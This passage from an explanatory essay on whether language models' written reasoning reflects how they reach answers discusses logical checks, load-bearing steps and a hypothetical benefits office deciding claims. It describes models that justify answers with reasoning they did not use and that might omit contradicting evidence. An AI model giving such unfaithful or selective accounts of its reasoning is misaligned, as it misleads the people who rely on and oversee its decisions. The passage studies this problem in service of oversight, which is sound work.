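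The fourth task needs no access to activations, and it directly connects the logical check to whether the model used its written reasoning. In the earlier triangle example, a program could calculate the perimeter from the written hypotenuse of 16, find that the model gave a different one, and conclude that the written 16 did not determine the answer. This works only when the reasoning contains a mistake with a predictable consequence, so it can't establish whether the model used its correct steps.

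### When checking the argument is enough

If all that matters is whether a particular answer is right, a valid argument from true premises is enough to show that it is. Barez and colleagues present a version of this view in which a model might reach a diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training data, then justify it with textbook medicine. A doctor can use the justification to verify the diagnosis even though it doesn't describe what the model did. Barez and colleagues reply that such explanations can lead to too much trust and hide systematic biases.

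In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) add the practical argument that outside researchers can check the written steps of many leading models but can't examine their weights and activations. They also argue that valid steps support claims about a model's reasoning ability more directly than evidence that the model relied on those steps does. They still ask researchers who treat written steps as evidence of reasoning to test whether the model depends on them.

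In the invented calculation, requiring steps to be load-bearing reduced the accepted steps from 900 to about 693 without lowering the share that were invalid, which supports the narrower claim about correctness. A benefits office with a reliable translation, true premises and a valid argument can pay Charlie without knowing whether the model also read the caseworker's note. The same applies to the next claimant if the office can check every decision this strictly.

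Few offices could rely on checking the written arguments alone. Many of their decisions would rest on evidence that other facts could overturn, such as a register that might be out of date, and a model that had already reached an answer might leave out a letter that contradicts it. The office may also want to check a sample of decisions and rely on the model for the rest. It could not learn from valid arguments in the sample what the model will do when a caseworker's note is wrong. To find out, it would have to change the note and see whether the answers change, or trace the note's influence inside the model.
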